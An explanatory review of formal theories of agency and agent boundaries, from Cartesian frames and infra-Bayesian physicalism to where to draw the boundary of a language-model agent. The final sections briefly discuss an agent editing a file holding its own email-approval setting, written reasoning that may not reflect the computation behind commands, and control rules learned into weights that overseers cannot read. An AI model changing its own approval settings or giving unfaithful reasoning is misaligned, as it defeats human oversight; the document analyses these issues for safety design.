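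The consistency condition still rules out many interpretations. For example, if a machine can move from any state to any other after any input, every consistent map must assign the same belief to all its states. But the condition can't test for agency by itself, because every machine has at least a trivial interpretation.

Later work by the same group strengthens the objection. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute both beliefs and a goal to a system from its behaviour alone. The goal is always to maximize the chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and environment. One such environment permanently removes any chance of success if the system ever does anything else. A rock could then count as an agent that believes it must lie still. They acknowledge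 that their framework can't yet identify which attributions are better, and suspect that accounting for the limits on an agent's thinking may help.

They also show that the beliefs that explain an agent's behaviour can differ from those that predict its observations. Suppose an agent needs only one success and has made one attempt, but can't tell whether it worked. There is a 0.9 probability that it did, in which case action A would bring a second success. If it failed, only action B can bring a first success. The agent should choose B, because its choice matters only if the first attempt failed. An observer can explain this choice by assuming the agent is certain that the attempt failed, or by assuming it gives failure the correct probability of 0.1 and has a goal that counts only the first success.

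These methods have trouble with the absent-minded driver. The driver's best policy is random, and McGregor and colleagues show that attributing a goal and beliefs to the driver can't account for that policy if the beliefs must update in their way.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) instead derives beliefs from the joint state of agent and world. It revises a 1970 claim by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that anything that successfully regulates a system must be a model of it. An observer first decides which pairs (z, s) of agent state and world state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of acceptable pairs that the system never leaves once inside. When the agent is in state z, it "believes" that the world is in one of the states that R pairs with z.

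For example, suppose a room warms by 1 °C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 °C when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 24 °C or above and on at 20 °C or below, and temperatures from 19 to 25 °C are acceptable. The temperature can cycle between 20 and 24 °C indefinitely, with "on" occurring only at 20 to 23 °C and "off" only at 21 to 24 °C, so these ranges are the thermostat's beliefs. But a larger R, with "on" at 19 to 24 °C and "off" at 20 to 25 °C, also keeps the room acceptable, and it gives the same thermostat vaguer beliefs.

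Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way always update consistently, as long as the agent is allowed to forget some of what it observes. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. In their view, the observer has to choose the goal, the set R and the boundary between the agent and its environment.

Adding a machine's physical state to S therefore doesn't settle what the machine believes. The physical state limits the possible interpretations, but to describe the machine's beliefs, a modeller also has to specify which variables belong to it and what their values stand for.

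### Looking for a program instead of a region

An observer must pick out a machine before applying an interpretation map to it. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) instead locates an agent by its program. The theory is an attempt at naturalized induction, the kind of reasoning about one's own hardware that Bensinger found missing in AIXI.

For an agent like AIXI, a hypothesis about physics would have to include a bridge of the kind Bensinger described, from physical states to the agent's observations. Kosoy and Appel point out that a bridge to a robot is about as hard to describe as a bridge to a random clump of dust in space, so the agent initially considers both equally plausible. The agent also gives too much weight to events that are simple from its own point of view. "Every pixel goes black" is a short description, so the agent may take seriously the idea that physics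 changes when someone throws a towel over its camera.

In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about two separate variables, physical states and what programs output. No part of the physical world is assigned to the agent in advance. Instead, an operation called the "bridge transform" determines which computations the physical universe is running. The agent can then check on which inputs the universe runs the agent's program. If one of those inputs is the sight of a green room, some copy of the agent is seeing a green room. In Life, a program might move across the grid or run in two places at once and still be the same program, even though no fixed region of cells would contain it.

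Ordinary probabilities don't work for this purpose. If an agent knows that 2 + 2 is 4, it can't usefully ask whether the universe is computing 2 + 2, because the result is the same whatever the universe does. The agent has to be uncertain about a program's output before it can ask whether the universe runs the program. Kosoy and Appel represent this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst case in the set. The agent also needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own future actions, so that it can compare actions it won't take.

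The theory has an odd restriction that an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, so is death. People can imagine fates worse than death, and it is unclear how the theory could represent their preferences. In a review about a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and wrote that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet", but still considered the theory the best guess about naturalized induction.

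## One system with several possible boundaries

There is often more than one reasonable way to decide which variables belong to an agent. For a blind person with a cane, the boundary might be at the hand or at the tip of the cane. A language-model agent might be the model alone, or the model plus the software around it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) provides a way to write down several boundaries for one system and compare what the agent can do under each.

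### Rain, sun and an umbrella

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W has three parts:

- A, the set of options open to the agent
- E, the set of options for the environment
- a function that assigns a world a · e to each pair of options.

A "world" here can be an entire history. Unlike Cartesian world models, a frame has no observations, internal states or time steps. Garrabrant instead derives counterparts of inputs and outputs from the table of worlds.

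In Garrabrant's example, the environment's options are rain and sun, and the agent is a person who may carry an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it rains | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it is sunny | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

A property of the world is a set S of worlds, such as the two worlds with rain. The agent's powers over a property have exact definitions:

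- The agent can ensure S if it has an option a for which a · e is in S for every e in E.
- It can prevent S if it has an option a for which a · e is outside S for every e in E.
- It controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It observes S if, for any two of its options a and b, it also has an option that gives the same world as a whenever the result is in S, and the same world as b whenever the result is outside S.

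If the person has only the options in the top two rows, they control whether they carry an umbrella, but they don't observe rain, because they have no option that gives the same result as "always carry" in rain and "never carry" in sun. With all four rows, they observe rain and also control whether the umbrella matches the weather.

Observing a fact in this sense means being able to act on it, which is different from sensing it. Someone who can see the rain but has sworn to carry an umbrella either always or never has only two rows to choose from again, and no longer observes the rain.

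Garrabrant proves that an agent can never observe a property it controls, provided the environment has at least one option. If a person who controls whether they carry an umbrella could also observe whether they carry it, they would have the option of carrying it if and only if they observe that they are not carrying it, which is impossible in any world. The same contradiction arises for a program that queries a reflective oracle about its own output and then does the opposite.

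A third column can represent a meteor that strikes before the person is born. The world in that column is the same in every row, so the person no longer controls anything. They can still ensure that either the meteor strikes or they carry an umbrella. They also "observe" the meteor under the definition, because all their options lead to the same world when it strikes.

### Moving the boundary

We can draw the agent's boundary in other places and keep the same four worlds. A powerless bystander has one row and four columns, one for each world. If we treat the person and the weather as a single agent, that agent has four rows and one column.

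We can also split the person's decision between two housemates, one who decides on rainy days and one on sunny days. For the rainy-day housemate, the other housemate is part of the environment, so the columns are rain, sun with an umbrella, and sun without one.

Four worlds give 2⁴ = 16 properties, including one that always holds and one that never does. Every agent here trivially observes those two.

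| Agent | Properties it can ensure | Properties it controls | Properties it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the top two options | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Person with all four options | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Rainy-day housemate | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Bystander | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Person and weather together | 15 | 14 | 2 |

Garrabrant explains that a bystander observes everything because it has only one option, so it trivially follows every conditional rule. An all-powerful agent observes nothing useful because it controls the facts and could always make an observation false.

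Moving the person's whole decision into the environment produces the bystander's frame. It still contains all four worlds, but it has only one row, so a planner has nothing to compare. Enlarging the world state until it includes the agent's choice has the same effect.

Two of these agents are "subagents" of the person with all four options. The person with the top two options is an additive subagent, which faces the same environment with fewer options, like someone who has made a commitment. The rainy-day housemate is a multiplicative subagent, which is like a member of a team who decides only part of what the team does.

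*Cartesian Frames* defines operations that move the boundary. "Externalizing" transfers part of the agent's choice to the environment, and "internalizing" transfers part of the environment's to the agent. The paper proves that every subagent relation breaks down into a commitment followed by a division into team members. Agents can also overlap. For example, a personal assistant can be a subagent of both a company and its sales department, but not of its finance department.

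### Where the options come from

Garrabrant's theory starts by assuming that an agent can choose freely from a set of options, and it doesn't derive those options from physical law. In the Game of Life, where the rule produces only one history, a modeller has to supply the other rows of the table. Cartesian frames describe what an agent like Emmy could do if she can choose, but they don't answer Demski and Garrabrant's question of what choosing means for her.

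For the same reason, a frame can't be used to find agents. Swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table gives an equally valid frame in which the weather is the agent and the person is its environment.

A frame also contains no probabilities, so the person can't use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. *Cartesian Frames* leaves probabilities for future work.

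### Whether a thermostat is an agent

If the weather can take the agent's place in a frame, we may wonder what makes the person an agent and the weather not one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer always depends on a "reference frame", a set of commitments that the observer brings. They start from four conditions for agency, largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each requires such a commitment:

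- **A boundary.** Someone wielding a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on the activity.
- **Being the source of one's actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. But methods that look for agents in causal models can give different answers when the modeller picks different variables.
- **A goal.** A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, and a thermostat stuck on one setting fits the goal of choosing that setting. The observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
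- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that assigns an action to each state gives different outputs in different states, but the rule itself never changes. Whether this is adaptive depends on which changes count.

The argument about goals is the most convincing because, as with the robot that cleans the room, behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal.

The argument about boundaries is weaker. A person and a person with a stick are different objects with different weights, yet nobody concludes that weight depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate that readers may treat the boundary differently from the other conditions, and reply that their case rests on all four conditions.

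A more serious objection is that Abel and colleagues call the observer's commitments arbitrary, which doesn't follow from the answer depending on them. Some commitments lead to better predictions than others. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat runs the heater for longer, while a stuck one doesn't respond. An observer who attributes the goal of a warm room to both will be wrong about the stuck one. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be used to choose a frame, but don't settle on a principle.

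Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and don't formally define a frame or give rules for converting between frames. Externalizing and internalizing provide conversion rules for the boundary, but not for the other three commitments.

### Values that depend on the boundary

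The choice of boundary affects calculations even when a system is clearly an agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns a video game from screen images, which some software first shrinks. The program's states are small images if the shrinking counts as part of the environment, and large images if it counts as part of the agent. The program behaves the same way in either case, but the different states give a different optimal value function Q*(s, a), which is the reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

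Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The learner can't see which situation it is in, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If its poor eyesight counts as part of the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the prediction has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the eyesight counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a true value of 0.5, and the prediction has no error.

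With unlimited data, a standard theorem guarantees this learner a reward of at least

v* − 2√(mean squared error),

where v* is the best achievable reward, here 0.5. The guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 with the eyesight inside the agent and 0.5 with it outside. A guarantee of −0.5 is worthless, because no reward is below 0. Jiang derives a different theorem that guarantees 0.5 under both descriptions.

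The best policy can also change. Suppose an agent takes one of two roads, then guesses "A" or "B" and earns 1 if it is right. The answer is A 90% of the time on the north road and 60% of the time on the south road. An agent that can see the answer earns 1 on either road, so it has no reason to prefer one. An agent that can't see it should go north and guess A, for an average of 0.9.

Jiang uses a problem of this kind to show that demonstrations by an expert with better information can be useless to a learner. The expert may take either road, so the learner never finds out that north is better. The same mismatch can arise in real game-playing programs. A planner can try out moves by copying the game's entire memory, including its random-number generator, which in effect gives it the result of every future dice roll, while a network trained to imitate the planner receives only the screen as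 input.

The expected reward of a fixed policy from the start of the task is the same wherever the boundary is drawn, because it can be estimated by running the policy many times and averaging the results, without deciding where the agent ends. Two observers who draw different boundaries can therefore agree on how well a system performs but disagree about how far it falls short of the best possible performance.

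### Three boundaries for a language-model agent

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides a language-model agent into a learned core, a surrounding program, and tools. The core produces text. The program builds the prompts, stores memory, enforces permissions, and controls retries and stopping. The tools search the web, run code, or act in other ways. The paper's "Cartesian cut" is the interface between the core and the program. All information the core receives about the program's state, and every action it proposes, must cross this interface as text or structured commands.

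*AgentFlow* (2026) gives a small example of such a system. A research agent can search the web and hand the job to an operations agent, which can send email. Every email requires approval, and the two agents share session memory. The approval rule, the handover and the shared memory are in the code around the language model.

A modeller can draw the boundary of this system in at least three places:

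| What counts as the agent | Agent state | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The core alone | The model's fixed weights and, during a call, the text it has produced so far | What will the model propose, given this prompt? Would another model do better in the same program? |
| The core and the program | Also the current transcript, which of the two agents is in charge, the approval setting and the number of retries | Will the system finish the job? Can it send an email without approval? |
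| The core, the program and their files | Also the session store, saved notes, and any code or settings on disk | What does one run leave behind for the next? Can the system change its own settings? |

With the boundary around the core, the session store is part of the world state, and the core receives information about it only through the prompt. This boundary makes models easy to compare but hides the cause of some failures. For example, if the program drops an old entry from the transcript, the core receives a different observation. A modeller who includes the program in the agent can describe the same event as forgetting.

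The boundary also affects what the agent can ensure. For example, the core alone can't ensure that an email goes out exactly when a person approves it, because that depends on an approval setting in its environment. The core and the program together can ensure it, as long as the email tool works.

Suppose the approval setting is in a file that the system can edit. Changing the setting is self-modification if the file is counted as part of the agent; otherwise it is an action on the world, like editing any other document. If other people and programs can also write to the file, a modeller who counts it as part of the agent has to let the world change the agent's state directly, as when a glider hits an automaton's memory in the Game of Life.

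The two agents share a session store, so they overlap if each includes its own memory. The modeller can accept the overlap, leave the store outside both agents, or treat the pair as a team with two subagents.

Interpreting test scores also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose a model completes 50% of a set of tasks in one program and 80% in another. If the boundary contains only the core, one agent has faced two environments, whereas if it also contains the program, two agents have faced the same environment. Both descriptions fit the scores, but reporting 50% as the ability of "the model" attributes a weakness of the program to the core. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that small changes to the program can therefore produce large and unexpected gains in capability, which makes it harder to judge in advance whether a system is safe.

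### Where to put control

The paper compares three designs, which differ in how much of the control over actions, memory and recovery from errors is inside the learned core:

| Design | Autonomy | Robustness | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services, which advise people but do not act on their own | Low | Depends on good advice and on people who don't rely on it too much | People keep the authority to act, but the system can still influence them |
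| Cartesian agents, which combine a learned core with an engineered program | Intermediate | Sensitive to the format of prompts and memory, and errors build up over long tasks | Developers can log actions, restrict tools and add automatic checks |
| Integrated agents, which learn most of the control themselves | High | Potentially better at adapting when conditions change | Harder to constrain or audit |

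A Cartesian agent's written reasoning can make oversight look easier than it is. Developers can read the reasoning because it passes through the same channel as the agent's commands, but it may not reflect the computation that produced those commands.

The paper makes a conceptual case for these trade-offs, drawing on earlier research and a comparison with animal brains, where prediction, memory and control of movement are closely connected. It reports no experiments comparing the three designs and treats the best choice as an empirical question. If Cartesian agents become reliable on long tasks whatever the details of the surrounding program, developers will have less reason to move control into the core. They will lose less oversight by moving it there if methods for auditing integrated agents keep up with the agents' autonomy.

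According to the paper, control will probably move gradually into the core unless developers deliberately resist this, because they increasingly train models on the results of whole sequences of tool use. A rule such as "stop after three failed attempts" may start as a line of code that anyone with access to the program can read and change. If a model learns the rule during training instead, the rule is in the model's weights, and an overseer has to test the system or study the network to find out when it will stop.
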